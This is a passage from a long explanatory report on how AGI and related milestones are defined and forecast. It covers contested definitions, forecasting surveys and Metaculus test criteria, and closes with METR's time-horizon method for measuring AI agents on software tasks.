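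*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* argues that the dispute over AGI is harder to end than the travellers' disagreement, which they can settle by naming a city. It draws on the philosopher W. B. Gallie's idea of an essentially contested concept, a term whose users argue endlessly about its correct application although none of them is confused. Democracy is a common example. To call a country democratic is partly to praise it, so people with different political values have reason to defend different definitions. "Intelligence" is also a term of praise. The paper claims only a partial fit, because Gallie also required the rivals to recognise a shared example of the concept, and it leaves open whether AGI has one. But it predicts that evidence about what AI systems can do will not settle the dispute by itself.

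The paper therefore offers a procedure for judging definitions and the claims based on them. An assessor rates each definition on five criteria. The paper's ratings are as follows.

| Definition | Usable test | Requires breadth | Clear about autonomy | Clear comparison standard | Stable over time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better than people at chosen tasks | Partial | Low | Low | Low | Low |
| OpenAI's Charter | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial |
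| *Levels of AGI* | Partial | High | High | Partial | Partial |
| Ten-domain score | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |
| Chollet's learning efficiency | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |

The assessor then records who wrote the definition, who gains from a verdict, who certifies it, whether outsiders can verify or appeal it, and who may revise the rule. These facts don't affect the ratings, since a company with an interest in the result can still write a good definition.

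The paper applies the procedure to an invented claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. A definition based on chosen tasks could support this claim. The ten-domain score did not, because it requires a system to match the adult in every domain. The phrase "well-educated adult" fits both definitions, and the paper concludes that nobody can judge the claim until someone specifies which one is meant.

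One researcher chose the definitions, rated them and ran the test, and admits in the paper that other assessors might rate them differently. The evidence also dates from 2024 and 2025, when the best competition entry solved 24% of the private puzzles in ARC-AGI-2. Astra has since come close to a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 in one harness. New evidence can therefore change the result under a fixed definition, even if it cannot show which definition to use.

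Irving's comparison and Gallie's idea probably each explain part of the dispute. A list like Marcus and Brundage's ten tasks can remove much of the vagueness. People could still disagree about whether a machine that completes the tasks deserves to be called intelligent, but employers and regulators rarely need to know that.

### Many goals or a different one

Borhane Blili-Hamelin and 15 colleagues think researchers should not organise their field around a goal on which they disagree so deeply. In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, they describe six traps that make it harder to choose good goals, and argue that talk of AGI makes each one worse:

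- The illusion of consensus arises when people use the same word and assume they want the same thing.
- "Supercharging bad science" means that a vague goal makes weak experiments harder to spot. Researchers may say a model has "imagination", for example, without asking whether its behaviour corresponds to the human faculty.
- Researchers presume value-neutrality when they present a political or ethical choice as purely technical. The paper puts Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence in this category.
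- In a goal lottery, money, fashion or luck decides which goals researchers pursue. The race for top benchmark scores is one example.
- Generality debt builds up when developers rely on a tool's flexibility to avoid deciding what it is for. The postponed work becomes harder later.
- Normalised exclusion leaves affected communities, other disciplines and researchers without huge computing budgets with little say.

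They recommend setting specific goals, pursuing many of them at once and involving more people in choosing them. Some might object that a better definition of AGI would avoid the traps, and they accept that *Levels of AGI* avoids the illusion of consensus. But they argue that people often want AGI because it offers one unifying vision, which conflicts with having many goals. They also think the term encourages inflated hopes and fears however carefully researchers define it.

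The argument is most convincing about the illusion of consensus, which comes from the word itself. Benchmark races and unequal access to computing would continue even if everyone stopped saying "AGI", and the paper argues that the term makes them worse but doesn't measure the effect. It also proposes that if the field must have a unifying goal, that goal should be to support and benefit human beings, which is harder to test than most definitions of AGI.

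In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), including LeCun, argue for a single new goal. They say a useful definition must be feasible, be internally consistent and provide a clear way to measure progress. They reject universal intelligence as unfeasible because no system with finite resources could do well in every environment a computer can simulate. They reject the ten-domain score as inconsistent because it treats human abilities as general, and OpenAI's Charter definition as impossible to assess because testers would face an ever-growing list of tasks. But the objection about consistency is mostly about the name, and Hendrycks and colleagues could answer it by calling their target "human-level cognition" without changing any of their tests.

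Goldfeder and colleagues begin their case for specialisation by arguing that people seem general to themselves because they do not notice what they cannot do. Magnus Carlsen, for example, may be the greatest chess player in history, but programmers can easily write software that plays far better, so he is good only by human standards. Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk objected that this argument confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence, and that a brain could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that real brains have limited time, memory and attention, so they can handle only a tiny share of all possible problems.

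For machines, they cite the "no free lunch" theorem, under which no single learning method is best for every problem. They infer that a system with fixed resources will do better at one task if it does not have to learn many others. Their main example is AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins. They doubt that one system will ever be the best at both predicting those shapes and folding laundry.

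The theorem is weaker support than it seems, because it covers every conceivable problem, including those with no pattern to learn. Real tasks often have a lot in common, and the paper accepts that learning several related tasks together can improve performance. It also accepts that a broad system could send each request to a specialised part of itself. A user would struggle to tell such a system from a general one.

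Their proposed goal, Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence (SAI), is AI that can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and to do useful tasks humans cannot. They would measure progress by how quickly a system acquires new skills. However, SAI only partly meets their own requirement that a definition be assessable, because they don't say which tasks count as useful or how fast is fast enough. Two testers could disagree about whether a system had reached SAI if one timed it learning Portuguese and the other timed it learning to weld.

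### Whether any threshold matters

Computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that AI development is approaching a threshold. In *AGI is not a milestone*, published in AI Snake Oil in May 2025, they contrast AGI with the nuclear weapon that the Manhattan Project set out to build. The explosion was unmistakable and the weapon changed world politics at once, but they expect neither to be true of AGI.

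Electricity, computing and the internet took decades to change the economy, because firms had to develop products, train workers and reorganise. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread at a similar pace. They also distinguish capability, which is what a system can do, from power, which depends on what people let it do. However capable an AI is, it cannot replace a medical researcher if society does not let it run large experiments on patients.

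Narayanan and Kapoor find every kind of AGI definition unsatisfactory because people care about AGI for its expected effects, but a definition has to describe the system. The Charter's definition depends on the state of the world, so no laboratory test can show whether a system meets it. Definitions based on human-like understanding depend on properties that are hard to observe, and those based on benchmarks encourage developers to chase scores. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that people could recognise AGI only in hindsight.

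They also say that a company's declaration of AGI would have no implications for businesses. When they wrote this, a declaration by OpenAI would have affected Microsoft's rights under the two companies' contract. But that effect came from the contract's wording and would not have helped other businesses plan.

Slow adoption is a good reason to expect gradual change in hospitals and law firms, but it is less reassuring about dangers that require only one user. A criminal who obtained a model that can break into computer networks could do serious harm in the week of its release. Narayanan and Kapoor rely mainly on human oversight to limit what AI systems can do, and expect business incentives and regulation to support it, but a criminal has no business incentive to maintain that oversight.

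They do make an exception for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build more capable AI systems. They doubt that it would accelerate progress without limit but accept that they could be wrong, so they want early-warning systems for it. They also say that either AGI or recursive self-improvement could arrive without the other. Like Toner, they recommend watching for a specific development.

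### Powerful AI and automated researchers

Dario Amodei uses "powerful AI" instead of "AGI" to be more precise about his predictions. AI Snake Oil quotes him as saying that such a system could prove unsolved theorems, write extremely good novels and write difficult software from scratch. It could also act on the internet, order materials and direct experiments. Narayanan and Kapoor object that the last three abilities describe power, which people can withhold, rather than capability.

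His list is easier to check than "most cognitive tasks", but a system might satisfy only part of it. If the proof of the Riemann hypothesis announced in November 2026 is correct, Claude has helped do the first thing on the list. Whether any AI has written an extremely good novel depends on who is judging.

Other milestones refer to a single kind of work. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, uses "automated coder" and "superhuman AI researcher". It also uses a broader term, "top-expert-dominating AI", which Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, describes as able to automate all white-collar work. Progress towards even the automated coder can't be measured directly, so the group estimates the task horizon it would require, meaning the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that an AI completes at a stated success rate. The group reports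 that one of its forecasters, Daniel Kokotajlo, was so impressed by Claude Opus 4.6 that he cut the 80% horizon he thought necessary from three years to one.

In *Self-sufficient AI*, Cotra (2026) writes that the term AGI "practically begs to be watered down". As a milestone that would be harder to dilute, she proposes a population of AI systems that has the chips, power stations and robots it needs to keep copying itself indefinitely if every human died. Her definition deliberately depends on deployment as well as ability. AI systems able to run a chip factory would not qualify if the robots needed to run it were not in place.

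In her newsletter, Cotra also divides the automation of a field into three stages. Suppose an AI company makes 100 units of research progress a year. It reaches adequacy when its AI systems could make some progress without people. It reaches parity when losing the AI would reduce progress more than losing the people, for example if progress would fall to 30 units without the AI and 40 without the people. The two losses add up to more than 100 because people and AI make each other more productive. The company reaches supremacy when progress would rise above 100 units without the people.

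These definitions are precise but hard to test in practice. No company will dismiss all its researchers to see whether its AI systems can manage alone, so Cotra expects it to be hard to detect when AI reaches adequacy. She also expects a period when nobody is sure whether a self-sufficient AI population exists, because people will still be doing a few jobs that may or may not be essential.

### New terms and old disputes

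Recursive self-improvement (RSI) shows how quickly a replacement for "AGI" can develop the same faults. *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026) lists definitions of RSI and related ideas going back to 1965. Even the definition of "superhuman AI researcher" changed during 2025. In April it meant a system that could do the best human researcher's job faster, and cheaply enough to run many copies. By December the system had to be 30 times faster, with 30 times as many agents.

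Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, distinguishes a "maximalist" version of recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which an AI designs its own successor, from a "prosaic" one, in which AI companies' productivity grows at a compounding rate. A company could meet the prosaic definition while people still made every important decision. *What do people mean by "recursive self-improvement"?* instead distinguishes AI that replaces human researchers from AI that redesigns itself while keeping its memories and goals.

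METR's *Economics of recursive self-improvement* (2026) says that such differences have caused a lot of confusion. After Anthropic reported on its progress, an article titled *RSI Is the New AGI* appeared. When OpenAI published material on the same subject, Willison wrote, "I think it's their new AGI."

These disputes are smaller than the ones over AGI, however. Both of Clark's versions are about how AI research gets done, while one definition of AGI might be about memory and another about wages. Mowshowitz accepts that RSI has no single starting moment but still finds it useful to ask when it has clearly begun, with people less and less involved and progress accelerating.

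A shared definition can also reveal a disagreement about facts. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and Timothy B. Lee, who writes the newsletter *Understanding AI*, both use her definition of self-sufficient AI. She thinks it is nearly imminent, and he thinks it may never happen. They argue about humanoid robots, profit incentives and skills that people learn by practice and cannot easily write down. Each new generation of robots will provide evidence about who is right.

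People may also dismiss new milestones once machines reach them. This is the AI effect, which Second Thoughts' *Toward Better AI Milestones* calls the "Great Cycle of AI Milestones". Milestones defined by their consequences should be harder to dismiss, since workers who had lost their jobs to an AI system would care little whether it was truly intelligent.

### What a loose word can still do

One reason to keep the term AGI is that people can work towards a shared goal without agreeing exactly what it is. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* accepts that a word used to coordinate people can be vaguer than one used to make verdicts. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues allow that a strong consensus on a single goal may be crucial in some cases, such as action on climate change. Toner points out that love and justice are useful concepts despite being fuzzy. She also sees an advantage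 in the vagueness of "AGI-pilled", slang for expecting AI to become extremely capable soon and to matter enormously.

A legislator worried about unemployment and another worried about losing control of AI might both vote for a public body that tests advanced systems. Describing its purpose as "preparing for AGI" could win both votes, where a narrower phrase would lose one. Safety researchers need the term less, because they can study how a system behaves without deciding whether it is AGI.

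The same looseness would be a serious fault in a law that required companies to notify a regulator before releasing AGI. A company could deny that its model qualified, and the regulator would struggle to prove otherwise. A law that named a measurable ability, such as breaking into a protected network without help, would be easier to enforce, and legislators could write it without agreeing on what AGI is. They could also set the threshold low, accepting some false alarms in return for an early warning.

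## How the definition chosen changes the forecast

A forecast of AGI has the same weakness as a law about AGI, because someone eventually has to decide whether AGI has arrived. Published forecasts range from 2027 to the end of the century, partly because forecasters disagree about how fast AI will improve and partly because they are predicting different events.

### Seven forecasts from four groups

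Metaculus, a website where anyone can make forecasts, runs two questions on general AI. The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a panel of experts and superforecasters, who are generalists with a strong record of accurate predictions. AI Impacts surveys researchers who have published at leading AI venues. The AI Futures Project combines mathematical models with its members' judgement.

The Metaculus dates below come from its July 2026 list of AGI questions, and the institute's come from *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026). Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports the latest AI Impacts survey. The AI Futures Project's dates come from *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026).

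| Forecast | What has to happen | Central estimate | Forecast made |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, "weakly general AI" | One system passes four set tests | August 2028 | July 2026 |
| Metaculus, "first general AI system" | One system passes four harder tests, one of them robotic | October 2032 | July 2026 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, AGI | AI is better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050 (experts) or 2047 (superforecasters), if before 2100 | April–May 2026 |
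| AI Impacts, high-level machine intelligence | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers | 2042 | December 2024 |
| AI Impacts, full automation of labour | Machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers | 2098 | December 2024 |
| AI Futures Project, superhuman AI researcher | A company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers and no AI | Likely in 2027 | November 2026 |
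| AI Futures Project, top-expert-dominating AI | AI is better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% chance before 2028 | November 2026 |

Two of the groups attach conditions to their dates. The Forecasting Research Institute's median date of 2050 applies only if AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert gave an 80% chance. The panel's overall chance of AGI by 2050 is therefore about 40%, half of 80%, and reaches 50% only in a later year. This calculation is rough because it treats the panel's medians as one person's beliefs. The AI Futures Project assumes that nobody deliberately slows development by much. If governments or companies do, a later arrival would not show that its forecast was wrong.

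The AI Futures Project has also changed which milestone it puts first. In April, its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gave Daniel Kokotajlo's median as mid-2028 for an "automated coder", the point at which a company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work. The 2027 forecast from November is for the superhuman researcher, a harder milestone, so comparing the two headline dates understates how much the group's forecasts changed. Eli Lifland's median for the superhuman researcher moved from about 2030 to 2027.

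### One survey, two wordings

The best evidence that wording matters comes from AI Impacts' 2023 survey. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at six leading venues the year before. Most questions went to a random subset. The question on high-level machine intelligence asked when unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and it received 1,714 usable answers. The question on full automation of labour asked when machines could do the same for every occupation, and it received 774 answers. Both questions included the instruction to "think feasibility, not adoption".

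The combined forecasts gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2047 and of full automation by 2116, 69 years later. The two dates ought to be close, because a machine that can do every task should be able to do every job. Optimism among one set of respondents is unlikely to explain the gap, because respondents were randomly assigned to the questions. The gap also appeared in AI Impacts' first survey, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017).

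Grace and colleagues say they do not know the cause but suggest several possibilities. Only the first question asked respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Respondents who got the second question had already estimated when AI could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and had named a job they expected to be among the last automated. Thinking about particular jobs may have made automation seem harder. Respondents may also have pictured physical work when they read "occupations" but not when they read "tasks", or ignored the instruction about adoption. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, makes a similar mistake about adoption when it states that the full-automation estimate requires economic deployment, which the question had expressly ruled out.

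The survey is therefore strong evidence that wording can change a forecast by decades, but weaker evidence about the two definitions themselves, which describe nearly the same event.

Even with the definition fixed, the form of the question made a large difference. Half the respondents gave the number of years for set probabilities, and their combined answer put high-level machine intelligence 17 years away. The other half gave probabilities for set years, and their combined answer put it 34 years away. Grace and colleagues weighted the two versions equally because they could not tell which was more accurate.

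The answers were also hard to reconcile. Respondents expected AI to take 27 years to solve a long-standing mathematical problem without human help, but slightly less time to be able to do every task that human workers do.

AI Impacts repeated the survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. According to Portfolio, the forecast for high-level machine intelligence moved to 2042 and the forecast for full automation to 2098, which narrowed the gap to 56 years. AI Impacts invited researchers at 19,874 email addresses, and 1,580 respondents remained in the analysis. Staff of the leading AI companies were probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the venues from which the survey drew its sample. The answers also predate the models released in 2025 and 2026. The series is still useful for tracking opinion because the wording has changed little.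 In 2016, the forecast for high-level machine intelligence was 2061 on nearly the same question.

*Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2019) surveyed people at three AI conferences about when AI would be able to automate a given share of the tasks that humans are paid to do. The median forecast gave an even chance of reaching 90% of tasks in 25 years and 99% in 50 years. Raising only the threshold doubled the wait, so forecasts can differ by decades depending on whether the definition requires "most" tasks or "virtually all" of them, even among people who agree about how AI will progress.

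### Who answers

Gruetzemacher and colleagues also found that every forecast varied with the conference a person attended. Those at a meeting on human-level AI expected it sooner, and with less uncertainty, than those at the two general conferences. People who think human-level AI is close are presumably more likely to attend such a meeting.

The same problem affects Müller and Bostrom's *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), whose respondents gave an even chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2040–2050. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) points out that 72 of that survey's 170 respondents had attended an AGI conference, while only 29 were among the 100 most-cited authors in AI. Müller and Bostrom also used the same term as AI Impacts, "high-level machine intelligence", but defined it in a way that was easier to meet, as a machine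 that could do most human professions as well as a typical person. The two surveys therefore differ in both respondents and definition, and nobody can say how much each contributes to the difference in their dates.

Asking different groups the same question avoids comparing forecasts based on different definitions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a pilot study in which participants estimated how likely it was that AI would soon make six years' worth of past progress in two years. The median estimate was 20% among experts in AI forecasting and 8% among superforecasters. Expertise does not always make such a difference, though. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, the experts' and superforecasters' forecasts for AGI were only three years apart.

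Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that in an October 2026 Cybernews survey of 103 researchers, 22.3% thought AGI already existed and another 24.3% expected it within two years. The survey defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. This definition requires less than AI Impacts' does, but it may not be the main reason the results differ, because the survey was also small and took place almost two years later.

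Definitions cannot explain the gap between two of the forecasts in the table. Top-expert-dominating AI is about as demanding as the Forecasting Research Institute's AGI, yet the AI Futures Project gives it a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028, while the institute's median expert says 2050, even assuming it arrives this century. The two groups disagree about how soon AI will become that capable. They also had different evidence, because the institute ran its survey before METR estimated that Anthropic is now making progress about twice as fast as it used to. Lifland and colleagues call that estimate the biggest single influence on their new dates. Even in their most aggressive model, the chance that AI would speed up progress that much by November had been less than 4%.

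Others were less convinced by the same estimate. Zvi puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally contradict such forecasts.

### Tests that anyone can check

Metaculus tried to avoid arguments about meaning by specifying tests. As *How would we evaluate if an AI is an AGI?* summarises them, a "weakly general" AI must do four things that a typical college-educated person could do easily:

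- pass a Turing test of the kind that would have won the Loebner Silver Prize, a contest in which judges try to tell a program from a person
- score at least 90% on a Winograd Schema Challenge, which asks, for example, what "it" refers to in "the trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big"
- reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, a US college entrance exam, working from images of the pages
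- explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play, seeing only the screen

A single system has to pass all four tests. In February 2026, the business professor Ethan Mollick wrote that AI had met every criterion except the Atari game, according to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026). But he credited the Turing test to GPT-4.5, the Winograd test to GPT-3 and the SAT to GPT-4, which does not meet the single-system requirement. GPT-4.5's success in five-minute chats also may not meet the Loebner standard. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) predicted that this test would be the hardest because it is the only one in which somebody actively tries to make the machine fail.

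A system could pass most of these tests without being general. The forum post *None of these indicators actually imply that the "AGI" meeting them would be dangerous or catastrophic to humanity* describes a hypothetical developer who further trains an existing language model on SAT questions, Winograd sentences and *Montezuma's Revenge*. The result would count as one system because the same network would handle all three, but the extra training would probably make it worse at unrelated tasks. It would still need to pass the Turing test, but nothing in the list requires it to learn a job or remember a client.

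The opposite error is just as possible. The question could stay open even after a model had run a company's accounts for a year, because nobody had published the model's score on a 1984 Atari game. This may be why the forecast has moved later while AI has improved. The Metaculus forecast for weakly general AI was October 18, 2025 when *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* opened on the betting market Manifold. By July 2026, the forecast was August 2028. One trader bet against the 2025 date because of the Atari game and the single-system rule.

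### Leaving the verdict to a judge

Metaculus's second question is closer to what most people mean by AGI. Its original title was *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised, tested, and publicly known of?*, but Metaculus later replaced "Artificial General Intelligence" with "general AI". The system must pass a two-hour Turing test with adversarial judges and assemble a complicated model car with suitable robotic hardware. It must also average 90% on a broad set of exam questions, with at least 75% in every subject, and solve 90% of interview-level programming problems at the first attempt.

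No laboratory has an obvious reason to organise all this, so the question allows other ways to resolve it. A copy of the criteria on Manifold lists three: a direct demonstration, a confident and credible statement by the developers that their system could meet the criteria, or a majority vote of the question's author and two AI experts he chooses. The second gives some influence over the result to a company that has a product to sell. The third makes forecasters predict three people's opinions as well as AI progress.

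Some traders doubt that even these criteria are strict enough. In Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, they bet on whether the system that eventually resolves the Metaculus question will really be AGI. The price implied a 76% chance that the question is too weak, but only a handful of people had traded, so the figure means little. The market's creator will resolve it according to whether he feels comfortable calling the system AGI, so even this check on a precise definition depends on one person's judgement.

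Having experts judge whether AGI has arrived helps only if forecasters trust them. The market on weak AGI in 2025 required "industry experts" to agree that it had arrived, and one trader refused to bet, saying such experts are biased. The Forecasting Research Institute uses its own panel, and its 80% forecast is the chance that most panellists will agree AGI exists before 2100. This provides a clear way to settle the question, but it makes the forecast partly a prediction of how experts will use the term "AGI" decades from now.

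Even when a threshold is written down, someone has to judge whether it has been met. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* quotes Anthropic's official forecast that AI would match Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines by late 2026 or early 2027. That date is close, and the forecast does not name anyone to make the comparison. Anthropic's safety policy also has a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of AI research. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who thinks Anthropic has already crossed it, though she presents this as her own reading of the policy and METR's report.

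### A question worth asking

A useful question would start from a consequence someone cares about and leave out the word AGI. For a person worried about office jobs, it might be this:

> By the end of 2029, will one AI system complete 300 paid office projects, each about a week's work for a professional, with clients accepting its work as often as the professionals' work, at no greater cost?

An independent body would draw the projects at random from records of real work after the developer had submitted the system, so that nobody could train it on those projects. Clients would not know who had done which piece. They would still have to judge whether a report or a program was good enough to pay for, as they already do. The body would need funding and a test date in advance. If it never ran the test, the organisers would cancel the question instead of recording a "no".

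Forecasters would give the probability of success by the deadline, rather than a date that assumes success will come eventually. They could give a second probability assuming nobody deliberately slows AI development. A separate question would cover how many companies use such a system, because ability and adoption may be years apart. Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, for example, says superhuman AI will probably exist before human-level AI has finished spreading through the economy.

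The answer would not cover nursing or losing control of AI, which need separate questions. It would also be expensive to obtain, because the professionals would have to do the same 300 projects for comparison, which is roughly six years of work for one person. That cost is probably one reason forecasting questions so often rely on exams and old video games.

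## How task horizon is measured and what it shows

METR has already paid professionals for a comparison like this, using software tasks instead of office projects. Its researchers time skilled people on each task, give AI agents the same tasks, and calculate each agent's task horizon in human working time. METR, which published the method in March 2025, calls this measure the "time horizon". A year later, The Indian Express article *How do you measure an AI boom?* described a chart of the results as an obsession among AI researchers and Wall Street investors, with AI companies fighting to beat one another's scores. METR is a non-profit in Berkeley, California, with about 30 staff, and it accepts free computing credits from the major AI companies but no money.

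### Timing people and testing agents

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, began with 170 tasks from three collections. The shortest 66 take a person one to 30 seconds each, and one of them is to pick out the shell script from four file names. Another 97 take one minute to 30 hours, and the last seven are machine-learning research problems that take eight hours each. One nine-minute task is to fix a bug in the input files for a molecular simulation. One eight-hour task is to make a program that tests trading strategies run 30 times faster. A computer can score every task.

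Each task also has to be a single piece of work. A thousand one-hour maths problems count as a one-hour task repeated a thousand times, because a thousand people could each do one. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives debugging a complex system as a typical long task, since each fix reveals new problems that make sense only to someone who knows what came before.

Kwa and colleagues collected more than 800 human attempts, totalling 2,529 hours, or about 15 months of full-time work. The participants were professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, which gives one very slow person less influence than an ordinary average would. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is two hours, while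 the ordinary average is two and a half. The researchers estimated the lengths of 21 tasks that had no human times.

These people knew their field but not the particular project, so METR advises readers to think of a two-hour task as two hours' work for a new hire or a freelancer. Someone who already knew the code would probably finish sooner.

Each agent attempted each task about eight times. For tasks with a graded score instead of a right answer, Kwa and colleagues set a pass mark based on human performance. On the eight-hour research problems, an agent had to match the average score of people who had worked for seven to nine hours. Kwa and colleagues also reduced the influence of large families of similar tasks, so a family of nine counts only three times as much as a single task.

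### The formula

The next step is to fit a curve that relates an agent's chance of success to the length of the task:

p = σ(β × (log h − log t))

- p is the probability that the agent completes the task.
- t is the time the task takes a skilled person.
- h is the agent's 50% horizon.
- β (beta) is the slope, which sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.
- σ (sigma) is the logistic function, 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which converts any number into a probability. It converts 0 into 50%.

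A computer fits h and β to the agent's successes and failures. When a task is exactly as long as the horizon, the two logarithms cancel and p is 50%. Because the formula uses logarithms, the factor by which the odds of success change between two tasks depends only on the ratio of their lengths. Going from one minute to two lowers the odds by the same factor as going from one hour to two.

For example, an agent might have a 50% horizon of four hours. With natural logarithms and a slope of 1, the formula simplifies to p = h/(h + t). The agent's chance of completing a one-hour task is 4/(4 + 1), or 80%, so its 80% horizon is one hour. For any slope β, the 80% horizon is h divided by 4^(1/β). The table shows the predicted success rates of three agents with this 50% horizon but different slopes.

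| Task length for a person | Slope 0.5 | Slope 1 | Slope 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 80% | 94% | 99.6% |
| 1 hour | 67% | 80% | 94% |
| 4 hours | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 16 hours | 33% | 20% | 6% |

All three agents would appear at the same place on METR's main chart. But an employer with many one-hour jobs would much prefer the third agent, because it fails at about one in 17 of them, while the first fails at one in three. The first would be the better choice for someone who needs an occasional success on a very long task and can easily check the results.

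Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, which corresponds to slopes between about 0.8 and 1. The gap was wider for Claude Opus 4.5, whose horizons on the original tasks were 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% and 27 minutes at 80%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. The 80% horizon was about the same as for older models, so the improvement was mainly on long tasks.

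METR does not publish a 99% horizon. With a slope of 1, an agent with a 50% horizon of four hours would have a 99% horizon of under two and a half minutes. Measuring a 99% horizon would require many very short tasks, and a few with faulty scoring could make the result unreliable.

### What the figure does not mean

METR describes the task horizon as a measure of a task's difficulty, so a four-hour horizon does not mean that the agent works for four hours. According to METR, agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), which uses METR's data to project how coding agents will affect the software business, also warns against reading the horizon as the time an agent can work unattended.

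The agent also fails at some tasks shorter than its horizon. In the example with a slope of 1, it fails at 6% of 15-minute tasks. The 50% success rate is also an average over tasks that differ a lot. METR found that GPT-5, which has a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded at about a third of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours. It always failed at another third, and its results varied between attempts on the remaining third. Retrying a failed task may therefore not help, because the agent may lack some ability that the task needs.

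The tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. There is a separate dispute about whether the results apply to less tidy work.

### Doubling times

Kwa and colleagues put the horizon of GPT-2 (2019) at two seconds and that of o3 (April 2025) at 110 minutes. Over that period the best horizon doubled every 207 days, or about seven months, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. The 80% horizon doubled every 204 days, so the choice of success rate barely affected the trend.

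The horizons and release dates of any two models give a rough doubling time. On METR's revised tasks, GPT-4 (March 2023) had a horizon of 3.5 minutes and GPT-5 (August 2025) had one of 214 minutes. That is about 61 times as long, or 5.9 doublings in 29 months, which gives a doubling time of 4.9 months. METR instead fits a straight line to the logarithms of all the leading models' horizons, so that one unusually high or low result matters less.

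On the original tasks, the same two models scored 5.4 and 138 minutes, which gives a doubling time of 6.2 months. The scores differ because METR replaced its first task suite, TH1, with a larger one, TH1.1, in January 2026. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, bringing the total to 228. The number of tasks lasting eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. The table gives METR's fitted doubling times in days, with 95% intervals where METR reports them.

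| Models included | TH1 | TH1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 (162–223) | 196, using TH1 results for the oldest models |
| Since 2023 | 165 (129–211) | 131 (107–161) |
| Since 2024 | 109 | 89 |

METR thinks the new tasks have a slightly different spread of difficulty. Older models did worse on them and the newest did better, which made the trend line steeper. Both suites show faster growth in recent years, but how much faster depends on the tasks, and the 89-day doubling time covers only two years of models.

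METR also moved its tests to different software, and ran five models on the original tasks under both systems to see how much the software affects the results. The horizon of o3 fell from 94 to 78 minutes, and that of Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 122 to 164. These differences are noticeable but much smaller than the uncertainty in either model's horizon.

Kwa and colleagues trust the trend more than any single horizon estimate, because errors in the tasks tend to affect all the models together. If the suite's two-hour tasks happen to be easy for AI, every model that attempts them looks better and the slope changes little. ErnestScribbler (2026) tested this in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* by allowing for uncertainty in the human task times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, while counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons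 by 28–47%.

This reasoning fails if an error grows with task length. ErnestScribbler could not rule out that METR had assigned stronger people to harder tasks, which would make those tasks look shorter than they are and could change the doubling time. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) also finds that going from three-minute to 30-minute tasks is much easier for AI than going from 30-minute to five-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases.

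Transcripts of failed attempts suggest why horizons grew. In 12 of the 31 GPT-4 failures that Kwa and colleagues examined, the model repeated an action that had already failed. OpenAI's later model o1 did so in two of 32. An agent that repeats its mistakes cannot get far with a task that takes many steps. However, o1 gave up too early in 16 cases, compared with eight for GPT-4, though o1's failures were on harder tasks.

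### From GPT-4 to Claude Mythos Preview

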